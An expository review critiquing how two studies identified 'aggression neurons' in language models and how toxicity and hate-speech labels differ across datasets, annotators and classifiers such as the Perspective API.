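Two research groups have looked for "aggression neurons" in language models. A neuron here is one of several hundred thousand units in a model's feed-forward layers. It outputs one number for each token (a word or piece of a word) and fires when that number is above zero. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asked whether a small number of these neurons govern how aggressive a model is. Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, asked whether the same neurons respond to aggression in different languages, and built a safety tool around those neurons. Both groups assembled an aggressive corpus and a non-aggressive one, then selected neurons that fire mostly on one of the two. Neither group began with a definition of aggression, so how the neurons relate to aggression depends on the texts in these corpora.

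### Threats and good news

Lee and colleagues started from 574 "harmful strings" in AdvBench, a dataset that researchers use to test whether they can break a model's safety training. Most of the sample strings in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, are violent. One threatens to kill the reader's family unless the reader hands over a password, and another urges the reader to shoot a neighbour. The samples also include a call to spread fake news, a boast about hacking into somebody's email, and a political opinion, or perhaps a joke, that nobody is above the law except the President.

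A language model generated two million texts modelled on these strings. Lee and colleagues scored them with the Perspective API, a Google tool that rates comments for toxicity, and kept the highest-scoring million. This filter favours some kinds of aggression over others. A veiled threat such as "It would be a shame if your daughter missed the bus" contains no rude words, so it would probably score low and be removed, while swearing aimed at nobody might well be kept.

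The non-aggressive corpus is based on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 conversations in which one American crowdworker tells another about a time they felt a particular emotion. Lee and colleagues took their seeds from conversations labelled with one of eight positive emotions: trusting, content, hopeful, joyful, confident, grateful, proud and sentimental. In one conversation labelled "proud", someone announces a promotion at work. A language model again wrote new texts from the seeds, and this time Lee and colleagues kept the million texts with the lowest toxicity scores.

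A death threat and the news of a promotion differ in more than hostility. The threat is a menacing demand that is addressed to "you" and mentions killing, while the other text is a happy first-person story that mentions work. A neuron that responds to commands, weapons or bad moods would fire much more on the aggressive corpus, even if it had nothing to do with aggression.

EmpatheticDialogues could have supplied a closer comparison. It covers 32 emotions, and about a tenth of its training conversations are labelled "angry", "annoyed" or "furious" (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018, *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*). Someone who tells a stranger how furious they were when a driver hit their car is angry but isn't attacking anyone. Including such conversations in the non-aggressive corpus would have reduced the chance of mistaking a neuron that merely responds to anger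 for an aggression neuron.

Positive emotion is a doubtful opposite of aggression. Quansah and Gagnon (2023) review evidence that aggression can feel good in *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*. In one experiment, angry participants reported more excitement, and showed a larger brain response to reward, when they won the chance to blast an insulting opponent with noise. A sentence like "I finally got even with him and I've never felt better" expresses joy and describes aggression, so it isn't clear which of the two corpora it belongs in.

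During measurement, the models processed each text as if it were a reply to a question, and this question also differed between the two corpora. Aggressive texts followed a request for the most aggressive or violent words and actions, while non-aggressive texts followed a request for the most peaceful or positive ones. A language model's activations at any token depend on all the text before it, so even a neutral sentence like "The shop opens at nine" could make a neuron fire after one request and not after the other.

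### Questions about dangerous technology

Basu and colleagues used TechHazardQA as their aggressive corpus. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) compiled its 7,745 questions for *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* to test whether models give harmful answers more readily as pseudocode than as ordinary prose. They call the questions harmful or unethical, but not aggressive. A typical question asks for help writing a program that secretly records what somebody types.

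The questions cover seven subjects, including nuclear technology, chemical weapons and cybersecurity, but 43% of them concern finance, social media or public health, where the most frequent keywords include "credit risk", "influencer marketing" and "medication adherence". Asking how to hide a bad loan from an auditor is dishonest and may well be harmful, but it is not an attack on anyone. Even asking about malware is at most preparation for aggression as psychologists define it, and the person asking might not intend any harm, for example if they are writing a novel.

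Basu and colleagues had a safety-trained model write the benign corpus. They don't say what the texts are about, or whether they are also questions. If the model wrote friendly remarks about cooking and travel, a neuron that responds to technical vocabulary would look like an aggression neuron. The model that generated TechHazardQA also returned ordinary questions, presumably on the same seven subjects. These would have been better benign texts, but Banerjee and colleagues discarded them by hand.

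Basu and colleagues then translated everything into French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. They translated the results back into English and dropped any text that had changed too much, which left 3,745 aggressive and 4,577 benign texts.

The two groups' aggressive corpora have little in common besides the name. Lee and colleagues' toxicity filter would probably remove most TechHazardQA questions because they are too polite. The threat about the password isn't a question about technology, so it wouldn't belong in TechHazardQA. Treating the two corpora as samples of one thing would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

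### How the formula selects a neuron

Both groups score neurons with the same formula, which they call aggression activation probability entropy. Let *a* be the rate at which a neuron fires on the aggressive corpus and *b* the rate at which it fires on the benign one. Dividing each rate by their sum gives two shares that add up to 1:

*A* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) and *B* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The score is the entropy of these shares,

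*H* = −(*A* ln *A* + *B* ln *B*).

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is divided between the two corpora. It is highest (ln 2, about 0.69) when the neuron fires equally often on both, and 0 when it fires on only one. Researchers pick the neurons with the lowest entropy.

Take two invented neurons. The first responds to words about weapons and fire, and the second to words about family and gratitude.

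| | Weapons neuron | Gratitude neuron |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires on aggressive tokens** | 9% | 2% |
| **Fires on benign tokens** | 1% | 38% |
| **Aggressive share, *A*** | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| **Benign share, *B*** | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| **Entropy, *H*** | 0.33 | 0.20 |

For the weapons neuron, *H* = −(0.90 × ln 0.90 + 0.10 × ln 0.10) = 0.095 + 0.230, which rounds to 0.33. The gratitude neuron has a lower score, so it ranks higher as a candidate, although it fires almost entirely on benign text. Swapping *A* and *B* leaves *H* unchanged, so the score measures how strongly a neuron's activity is skewed towards one corpus, but not which one.

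Basu and colleagues deal with this by requiring *A* to be larger than *B*, which excludes the gratitude neuron. Lee and colleagues say that the lowest scorers are "aggression neurons" or "non-aggression neurons" but give no rule for telling them apart, so the set they later manipulated may contain both.

Neurons that rarely fire cause another problem. A neuron that fires on a single token in the aggressive corpus, and never in the benign one, has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original version of the formula, excluded such cases by requiring a neuron to fire often on at least one corpus. Neither aggression study reports such a requirement.

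The two studies also calculate the rates differently. Lee and colleagues divide the number of firings by the number of tokens, whereas Basu and colleagues' formula, as written, divides it by the number of documents, so the result depends on text length. Suppose a neuron fires on 10% of tokens in both corpora, but the aggressive texts average 30 tokens and the benign ones 15. It fires 3 times per aggressive document and 1.5 times per benign one, so *A* is 0.67 and the neuron meets Basu and colleagues' extra condition despite having no preference for aggressive text. Its entropy of 0.64 is too high for it to be selected, but the same bias would shift every neuron's score towards whichever corpus has the longer texts.

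### Neurons for language, subject and mood

As with any contrast dataset, a consistent difference of any kind between the corpora can make the two rates differ. If someone replaced the aggressive corpus with court judgments and the benign one with recipes, the formula would return neurons that could just as well be called "law neurons".

Researchers have used this formula, or close variants of it, to find many kinds of neurons. Tang and colleagues fed models Wikipedia text in several languages and found "language-specific" neurons. *MMNeuron* (2024) uses the formula to find "domain-specific" neurons from collections of images and text in five subject areas. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used a similar entropy score to find neurons for six emotions, including anger, and four rhetorical devices, including sarcasm. In each case, the researchers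 named the neurons after the labels on the texts. Lee and colleagues' corpora differ in subject, emotion and manner of speaking at once, so their results could include neurons of all these kinds.

Later work on the language neurons illustrates the risk. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that much of these neurons' apparent response to language was a response to script. They converted sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters, without changing the words or their order, and selected the neurons again. A neuron for Hindi should fire on Hindi in either script, but typically fewer than 30% of the neurons selected for either version were selected for both. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which ruins the grammar but keeps the spelling, usually changed the selection much less.

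Tang and colleagues could not have found this in their corpora, because every language came in its usual script. They did notice a hint of it in Chinese and Japanese, where about a quarter of the neurons were the same, and they suggested that this was because the two languages share some characters.

Basu and colleagues' translations protect against this error. They keep only the neurons that pass the selection in all seven languages, and a neuron that responds to Latin letters or the spelling of an English word is unlikely to pass in Japanese. But translation preserves a text's subject along with any aggression in it, so a neuron that responds to dangerous chemicals such as nerve gas could pass in every language. Their title asks whether models share "an aggression circuit" across languages, but their procedure would also give a positive answer if the shared circuit were for chemistry. They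 define an index of overlap between the languages' sets of neurons but report no values for it.

The selected neurons may still be related to aggression. If a neuron did respond to hostile intent, this method would probably find it, but it would also find many others and give no way to distinguish it from them.

### Four meanings of aggression in one study

After selecting their neurons, Lee and colleagues wrote 75 questions to measure how aggressive a model was. The questions were inspired by Buss and Perry's questionnaire, which covers physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each answer showed "aggression or harmful behavior", and the percentage that did was the tested model's aggression score. The study therefore used "aggression" in four senses, none of which matches its meaning in SEDATE.

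| Where the label applies | What counts as aggression | Nearest human kinds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvBench strings** | Threats and incitement, with some scams and slogans | Physical and verbal, occasionally proactive | Relational aggression, and usually any sign of provocation |
| **Toxicity score** | Offensive wording | Open verbal aggression | Polite threats, and all information about motive |
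| **The 75 questions** | Revenge, punishment and expressions of anger | Mostly reactive, plus anger as a feeling | Aggression for money or status |
| **GPT-4o-mini's verdict** | Aggression or any harmful behaviour | All kinds together | Any distinction between kinds, or between aggression and other harm |
| **SEDATE's questions** | Requests for hazardous information | At most, preparation for proactive aggression | Insults, threats, anger and retaliation |

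Relational aggression is almost absent from these datasets. *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?* gives as examples acting cold towards a peer until they give in to a demand and threatening to reveal someone's secrets unless they comply. Text involving such behaviour would seldom contain the language that a toxicity filter picks up. It appears in Lee and colleagues' study only incidentally, for example when an answer about defeating an opponent recommends a smear campaign.

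The distinction between reactive and proactive aggression is missing for a different reason. Most AdvBench strings are single sentences without context, and a reader can't tell from "I'm going to hurt you" whether the speaker is reacting to an insult or attempting a robbery. Many of the 75 questions do supply a motive, such as betrayal, insult or injury. But answering them requires a considered plan of revenge, which combines provocation with calculation and so doesn't fit neatly into either category. In the quadripartite typology, such plans would count as controlled and aversive, like the arsonist who waits three weeks.

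The questions also differ from the questionnaire that inspired them, in which people describe themselves. Lee and colleagues ask a model to describe the harshest revenge it can think of, or to act out its anger. A crime writer could answer well without being aggressive, and a model that does so may just be following instructions. The score seems closer to a measure of whether the model complies with unpleasant requests.

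Two of the published replies show how much the meanings can differ. When Lee and colleagues asked an unaltered Llama model to express its inner anger as strongly as possible, it produced a tirade in capital letters about being treated as a toy. A manipulated Qwen model, asked how it would destroy an opponent, gave a calm numbered list that included both lawsuits and assassination. A toxicity filter would presumably score the tirade higher, but the list is much more dangerous. If that pattern is common, the score that Lee and colleagues used to choose their texts and the verdict they used to judge their models could rank the same replies in opposite orders. Running Perspective on the models' answers would have been a simple check for convergent evidence, but they report no such comparison.

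GPT-4o-mini, which gave the verdicts, also had instructions to pass any non-aggressive reply, even if it was ungrammatical or illogical. In one condition, a model's output collapsed into repeated punctuation, and its aggression score fell. Lee and colleagues recognise that this model had broken down rather than become safer, but they could not have known this from the score alone.

### Do the neurons control aggression?

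Silencing the selected neurons and amplifying them could both raise rated aggression, which in one model went from 3% of answers to 36% at its highest. This is odd if the neurons simply control how aggressive the text is, because silencing and amplifying them should then have opposite effects. The set may have been mixed. If some of the neurons make kind text more likely and others make threats more likely, silencing the first group might have much the same effect as amplifying the second.

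Another possibility is that the interventions interfered with the models' safety training. All four models had learned to refuse harmful requests, and most of the 75 questions are harmful requests. Disturbing enough neurons of any kind might weaken the refusals and so raise the score without making the model more aggressive. Disturbing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would test whether the score rises as much. Lee and colleagues report no such control, although some studies of other neurons do, including *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026).

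Tang and colleagues' original experiment shows how controls help interpret an effect. GPT-4 rated a model's answers to Chinese questions at 4.30 out of 10. The rating fell to 4.18 when the researchers switched off random neurons, and to 2.46 when they switched off the neurons for Chinese. Switching off the Chinese neurons barely changed the rating for Vietnamese answers, which went from 3.70 to 3.64. The effect was therefore larger than that of random damage and somewhat specific to Chinese. A comparable test for aggression would check that switching off the aggression neurons affects other categories, such as fear or profanity, less than it affects aggression.

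Zheng and colleagues found a similar puzzle in a harmless setting. When they silenced the neurons they had selected for anger, the model became about 8 percentage points better at recognising anger in dialogue. The same happened with happiness, disgust, humour and other categories. They suggest that other parts of the model take over from the silenced neurons. They then developed a gentler intervention that did lower accuracy, but the drop is weaker evidence because they tuned the intervention on development data, strengthening it whenever accuracy failed to fall. Their results suggest that a neuron can fire selectively on a category without the model needing it to handle that category.

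The size of Lee and colleagues' effects also calls for some caution. They used only 75 questions, so the rise from 1% to 5% in their smallest model means going from about one objectionable answer to about four. The headline figures are also the highest across many settings, and the maximum of many noisy results tends to be large even when the typical effect is small. The jump to 36% is too big to dismiss on these grounds, but it still needs a random control before anyone can attribute it to aggression.

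### Transfer to other kinds of harm

SEDATE measures the average activity of its selected neurons while a model generates text. If the activity rises above a threshold, the tool dampens those neurons and shifts the model's internal activations towards their average for benign text. If the activity stays high, it replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

Basu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that this works. The selected neurons were more active on aggressive than on benign inputs in every model and language where they made the comparison. This evidence is nearly circular, since they chose the neurons for that difference. Their results on new material are more informative. For the basic Llama model in English, SEDATE reduced an automatic harm score by 0.43 on TechHazardQA, and by 0.19 to 0.36 on four other collections of harmful requests that had played no part in selecting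 the neurons. The harm score also fell in languages outside the original seven, but unevenly. For the same model, it fell by 0.21 in Portuguese but only 0.05 in Arabic.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture "a dataset-agnostic notion of harmful activation". The transfer makes it unlikely that SEDATE depends only on quirks of wording in TechHazardQA. But general harm is a different construct from aggression, and the evidence bears only on harm. Two automatic classifiers, a language model acting as judge and a small panel of human annotators assessed how safe or harmful the replies were, but none assessed aggression. The new datasets also resemble TechHazardQA. HarmfulQA, for instance, consists of about 1,960 harmful questions on subjects such as literature, geography and mathematics, according to *Safety Arithmetic* (2024). The results show that SEDATE transfers from one set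 of harmful questions to another, but it is unknown whether it would recognise a threat or a cruel rumour.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the neurons. SEDATE combines dampening, a push towards benign text and a fallback refusal, and Basu and colleagues don't test these parts separately or try the tool with randomly chosen neurons. The fallback refusal could account for some of the benefit, because a refusal is a safe answer to any harmful question, whatever triggered it.

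Counting the neurons that appear on both groups' lists would help, and anyone with the lists could do it because both groups studied the same versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. If each group had picked 1% of a model's neurons at random, about 0.5% of the neurons on at least one list would be on both. A much higher figure would be some convergent evidence, though it might only mean that both groups had contrasted unpleasant texts with pleasant ones. A figure close to chance would suggest that the two studies had used one name for different things. Basu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

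Basu and colleagues' most useful discriminant evidence comes from a side effect. SEDATE barely changed most of the models' ordinary abilities, including arithmetic and answering questions about a passage, but it made their summaries of news articles worse. The researchers measured this with ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary from 0 to 100. Their text gives the largest loss as 7.6 points, but the largest in their table is 5.2, for a model that started at 29.8. They explain that articles describing violence or crime can activate the aggression neurons even though the task is harmless.

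This explanation is plausible, but Basu and colleagues did not test it by comparing violent articles with peaceful ones. Summary length is unlikely to be the whole cause, because arithmetic solutions are also long and performance on them barely changed. The two Qwen models lost less than 0.1 points on the same articles. Their neurons may distinguish reports of violence from harmful requests more reliably, or the tool may have intervened less often, since its safety benefits were also smaller in those models.

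If Basu and colleagues are right, the neurons in several models respond at least partly to violence as a subject. This would be unsurprising, since much of the corpus is about bombs, nerve agents and malware. A court report that a man stabbed his brother describes aggression but is not itself aggressive, so a measure of aggression should distinguish it from a threat.

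## Do toxicity and hate-speech labels mean the same thing across datasets?

The Perspective API, which Lee and colleagues used to select their aggressive texts, has probably shaped what AI researchers mean by "toxicity" more than any other tool. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It gives a short text separate scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training text in 29.

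### A prediction about readers

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The second condition depends on how readers are likely to react, not on whether the writer wants to hurt anyone or whether the comment does any damage. "You absolute muppet", meant fondly, might drive nobody out of a football forum but several people out of a bereavement group.

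Perspective scores the text alone, so it can't distinguish a comment on the football forum from the same comment in the bereavement group. It was also trained on looser labels than its definition of toxicity suggests. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason.

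It isn't clear that toxic comments generally drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations attracted more replies. These results don't quite refute Jigsaw's assumption, since someone can leave an argument but stay on the site, and a long thread may come from a few people who kept arguing after everyone else left. But they suggest that the same comment repels some readers and attracts others.

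The scores are also hard to interpret. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. However, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If 0.8 means that a comment from that collection has an 80% chance of being toxic, the odds are 4 to 1. In a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score would be 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, which is a 17% chance.

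The meaning of Perspective's toxicity score has changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

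Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Several tools could replace it, but they don't share a definition of harmful text. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has its own thirteen categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. Two papers that report "toxicity" in 2027 may therefore be less comparable than two that used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new tools with Perspective.

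### Six datasets and their names

Researchers noticed early that their labels overlapped. In *Understanding Abuse* (2017), Waseem, Davidson and colleagues observed that one team counted racist and sexist remarks as a kind of insult while another called similar remarks hate speech. Some messages were hate speech under one set of guidelines but only offensive under two others. Waseem and colleagues suggested replacing the competing names with two questions, whether the abuse targets a particular person or a general group and whether it is explicit or implicit. "Go kill yourself" targets a person explicitly, while sarcastic praise for a beauty contestant's intelligence does so implicitly. Neither question concerns motive, so the scheme can't distinguish reactive from proactive aggression.

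They also argued that people agree more about cyberbullying, which has an identifiable victim, than about hate speech, but their evidence compares two different measures. They cite 93% raw agreement in a study of cyberbullying, and kappas of about 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance. If two raters each flag 10% of posts at random, they will agree on about 82% of posts, mostly because neither flags them. Agreement of 93% would then give a kappa of (0.93 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.61, which is near the bottom of the range for the other labels.

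Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the labels of six English datasets. The definitions alone show that a label can cover more than the word ordinarily means. In HatEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, a hateful message can count as aggressive if it expresses frustration that the government favours immigrants. A complaint about refugees getting free flats could therefore be labelled aggressive, though it threatens nobody and may contain no rude words.

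Fortuna and colleagues then represented each message by the average of its word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. They averaged the messages under each label and measured the distances between these averages. The hate-speech labels of two Twitter datasets were close together. However, "toxic" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments was far from "aggression" in TRAC, a set of Facebook comments, although both were meant as umbrella terms for bad behaviour online. TRAC's "aggression" was closer to "racism" in another dataset than to Jigsaw's "toxic".

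Such averages depend heavily on the topic. TRAC's comments come largely from Indian news and politics pages, so even its harmless comments would probably be far from harmless comments on Wikipedia. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the distances mix differences in the trait with differences in the method of collecting text. Subtracting the average of each source's harmless messages would have removed some of the differences due to method.

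In their other experiment, they used F1 to measure how well Perspective's toxicity score separated each label from harmless messages in the same dataset. F1 combines the share of harmful messages that a detector flags with the share of flagged messages that are harmful, so it depends on how common harmful messages are. A detector that flags 80% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones gets an F1 of 0.86 on 5,000 of each. The same detector gets 0.37 on 100 harmful messages and 5,000 harmless ones.

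Perspective had a higher F1 on toxicity in a dataset of tweets than on toxicity in Jigsaw's own Wikipedia comments. This may not reflect a difference in meaning, because harmful messages make up 83% of the tweets and only 10% of the Wikipedia comments, and a larger share of harmful messages tends to raise F1. The more important comparison here is with TRAC's aggression, where Perspective's F1 was lower than on either of the other datasets. Since 58% of TRAC's messages are aggressive, its F1 should have been higher than on the Wikipedia comments, so something else must explain the low score. Differences in dialect and subject may partly explain it, but so may a real difference between aggression and toxicity.

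### Overt and covert aggression

*Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (Kumar, Reganti and colleagues, 2018) presents the collection from which TRAC comes and describes verbal aggression as language intended to damage a person's social identity and lower their status. Aggression is overt when the words or grammar openly express it, and covert when it takes the form of satire, a rhetorical question or insincere politeness. One example of covert aggression is a question to somebody about whether an "anti-national" can get bail.

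Their account of intention is inconsistent, because their definition requires an intent to damage but they later say that aggression analysis concerns only language, not intention. They do distinguish aggression from abuse, since friends may use abusive words in banter and an aggressive comment may contain no abuse.

The full scheme also recorded whether a comment attacked someone, defended the victim of an earlier attack (sometimes by counterattacking), or encouraged the attacker. An aggressive defence is the closest match to reactive aggression in any of these datasets. But the public competition based on the collection used only three classes: overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive and non-aggressive.

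*Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) reports that 30 teams submitted systems. The best scores on Facebook comments were 0.64 in both English and Hindi, using an F-score averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. On a surprise set of tweets, the best scores were 0.60 for English and 0.50 for Hindi. *Evaluating Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2020) describes a sequel that used YouTube comments in Bangla, Hindi and English and added a separate task on gendered aggression.

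Current language models would probably do better than those older systems, but the labels limit how well any system can score. In a trial with four annotators and about 500 texts, agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The team then tightened its guidelines, but after the competition the organisers still conceded that some of the labels looked "highly implausible". A model that classified every comment correctly would lose points for disagreeing with those labels.

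### The same texts under five definitions

Comparing datasets can't show whether a difference comes from what a label means or from the texts it was applied to. Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, addressed this by having people relabel the same texts. She took 1,000 texts in equal numbers from four sources: the hate-speech part of the tweet collection, its offensive part, TRAC, and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. American crowdworkers judged them under five definitions, one each for toxicity, hate speech, offensiveness, abusiveness, and a catch-all category for anything that was at least one of these.

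The raters agreed poorly. Alpha was most consistent for toxicity and the catch-all category, but stayed below 0.5 for both. Raters didn't agree more consistently when they used the definition that matched a text's original label. For example, agreement on the hate-speech tweets was more consistent under the toxicity definition than under the hate-speech definition.

Korre then trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on other texts from each source with their original labels. The table gives its accuracy on held-out texts from the same source, first against the original labels and then against the new ones.

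| Source of texts | Original labels | Toxicity | Hate speech | Offensiveness | Abusiveness | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate-speech tweets** | .82 | .75 | .64 | .64 | .63 | .76 |
| **Offensive tweets** | .82 | .72 | .63 | .66 | .61 | .76 |
| **TRAC comments** | .68 | .50 | .53 | .55 | .51 | .47 |
| **Wikipedia comments** | .74 | .85 | .61 | .68 | .61 | .83 |

On TRAC, the classifier performed at about chance level against all five sets of new labels. Aggression was not one of the five definitions, so this is some evidence that TRAC's labels track something different from the other four names. American raters may also have misunderstood sarcastic comments about Indian politics, which would produce a similar result.

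The fall of 18 percentage points in the first row, from .82 to .64, is more surprising. Korre took her definition of hate speech from the team that had compiled those tweets, so the texts and the definition stayed the same while the raters and the procedure changed. The drops elsewhere in the table therefore can't be due to the definitions alone. Having a second group of raters label the same texts under the same definition would show how much disagreement to expect even when the definition doesn't change.

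A longer definition doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In another experiment, Korre asked three people with training in law or criminology whether 100 hateful tweets were open to prosecution under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Each spent about ten hours on this. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.25 for Greek law, 0.31 to 0.59 for Italian law and 0.30 to 0.61 for British law. The tweets gave little context, and the experts found it hard to judge whether a tweet could really incite violence.

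Researchers now often use language models to make such judgements. Xiong (2026), in *Which definition of hate speech does the default behaviour of large language models …*, tested which definition of hate speech Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 apply when given none. Both classified hateful texts accurately and identified the target groups well, but they misapplied a criterion concerning dominance, treating nearly all hostile speech as dominating. A model can thus classify a text correctly while misidentifying what makes it hateful. Because both models made the same mistake, agreement between them would be weak convergent evidence. Korre also had a language model label 1,000 more tweets for prosecutability, but training on these labels did not improve smaller classifiers.

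### Placing texts on one scale

The main attempt to build a better measure is the Measuring Hate Speech project of Kennedy and colleagues (2020). They replaced the single question of whether a comment is hate speech with ten ordinal items, which are questions whose answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. Thousands of American crowdworkers answered these questions about comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. For example, they rated how far a comment insults or humiliates a group, treats it as less than human, or supports violence against it.

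The project combines the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of exam questions on the same scale. Here a comment takes the place of the pupil. For an item with a yes-or-no answer, the model is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ*,

where *P* is the chance that a rater says yes, *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how hateful a comment must be before people usually say yes to that item, and *ρ* is how reluctant the rater is to say yes. When an item has more than two answers, the same equation applies to each step from one answer to the next, with an extra term for the size of the step.

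In an invented example, a comment has *θ* = 1, an easy item about insults has *δ* = −1 and a hard item about violence has *δ* = 2. Two raters, Anna and Ben, have reluctances of *ρ* = 0 and *ρ* = 1. Anna has an 88% chance of calling the comment insulting and a 27% chance of saying it supports violence. For Ben, the chances are 73% and 12%. A simple average of votes would make a comment look milder if it happened to go to several people like Ben. The Rasch model corrects for this by estimating each rater's reluctance from all of their answers. It produces a continuous score that runs from supportive speech to calls for extermination.

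This is much closer to a systematized concept than a single label is, since a critic can object to a particular item or to its place on the scale. But it relies on the strong assumption that if Ben is stricter or more lenient than Anna, he differs from her by the same amount on every comment and item. If Ben notices racism as readily as Anna does but misses sexism, no single value of *ρ* describes him. Researchers can look for raters and items that fit the model badly, but removing them also makes the remaining data look more one-dimensional.

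The single scale is also questionable, because a calm proposal to deport every member of a religion and a string of slurs at a bus stop may get similar scores for quite different reasons. This matters little to a moderator deciding which comment to look at first, but someone training a probe on the scores may end up with one that detects a mixture of contempt, vulgarity and support for violence.

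### When raters disagree

Raters can disagree for at least three reasons. A tired rater may press the wrong button, two raters may rank comments in the same order but set different thresholds for applying the label, or they may be judging different things. Adding more raters will average out the first kind of disagreement, and a Rasch model can correct for the second. The third is a version of the jingle fallacy within a single dataset, since raters are using the same label for different things, and averaging their ratings only hides the difference.

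Much of the disagreement is systematic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. These groups could just have a lower threshold for toxicity. Waseem and colleagues cite a pattern in which annotators called racism hate speech more often than they did sexism, which looks more like a difference in meaning. Labels also vary with nationality. Korre describes a study in which annotators from five countries, including Singapore, South Africa and the United States, all agreed on only 59.4% of texts.

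Whether the raters in the minority are wrong depends on how the label is defined. If a toxic comment is one that drives readers away, a rater who says "I'd leave" is reporting that effect, and the only question is whether the raters resemble the forum's readers. Raters can be mistaken about aggression if it is defined as intent to harm someone, because they are judging what the writer intended.

Jigsaw's Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million public online comments, records disagreement among raters in its toxicity scores. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* explains that usually 3 to 10 people rated each comment, and that if 7 out of 10 called it toxic, a system might predict a 70% chance that a given person would. But a score of 0.5 could mean that everybody found the comment borderline, or that half the raters found it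 vile and the other half found it harmless. Most researchers then apply a cut-off, often 0.5, which labels both kinds of comment "toxic".

### How a probe inherits its label

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) examines whether a probe still works after being used to train a model. The probe learned to represent toxicity through a chain of proxies.

1. Crowdworkers read comments from online discussions and judged whether they were toxic, under Jigsaw's instructions.
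2. The makers of Detoxify trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa to predict such judgements.
3. Wehner and Fritz gave toxic comments from Civil Comments to Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and asked it to respond. The classifier scored the replies, and those with at least 0.5 became the toxic examples.
4. For each reply, they averaged the model's activations over the generated words. They then fitted a logistic regression to 500 replies, which gave them a probe for the classifier's verdicts.

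Nobody in the fourth step asked whether a reply would make a person leave a discussion. The texts also changed from human comments to a small model's replies, and it's unclear what leaving would mean when the only other participant is a program. One advantage of the design is that every prompt was toxic, so the probe could not succeed merely by telling toxic prompts from harmless ones.

The probe learns the classifier's mistakes. Detoxify's makers warn that the classifier tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. If Gemma replies "Damn, that's awful, I'm sorry", the classifier may label the reply toxic, and the probe will learn to do the same. A high AUROC shows only that the probe predicts the classifier's labels well, including the wrong ones.

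A probe can predict a toxicity classifier's scores well and still predict readers' judgements of toxicity much less well. Suppose the classifier's scores correlate .6 with readers' judgements and the probe's scores correlate .9 with the classifier's. If the probe's scores are related to readers' judgements only through the classifier's scores, they will correlate .6 × .9, or .54, with those judgements. Without that assumption, the correlation could in principle be anywhere between .19 and .89, because the activations might contain information that the classifier lacks. The probe could therefore match readers' judgements better than the classifier does, but without new judgements from people there is no reason to think that it does.

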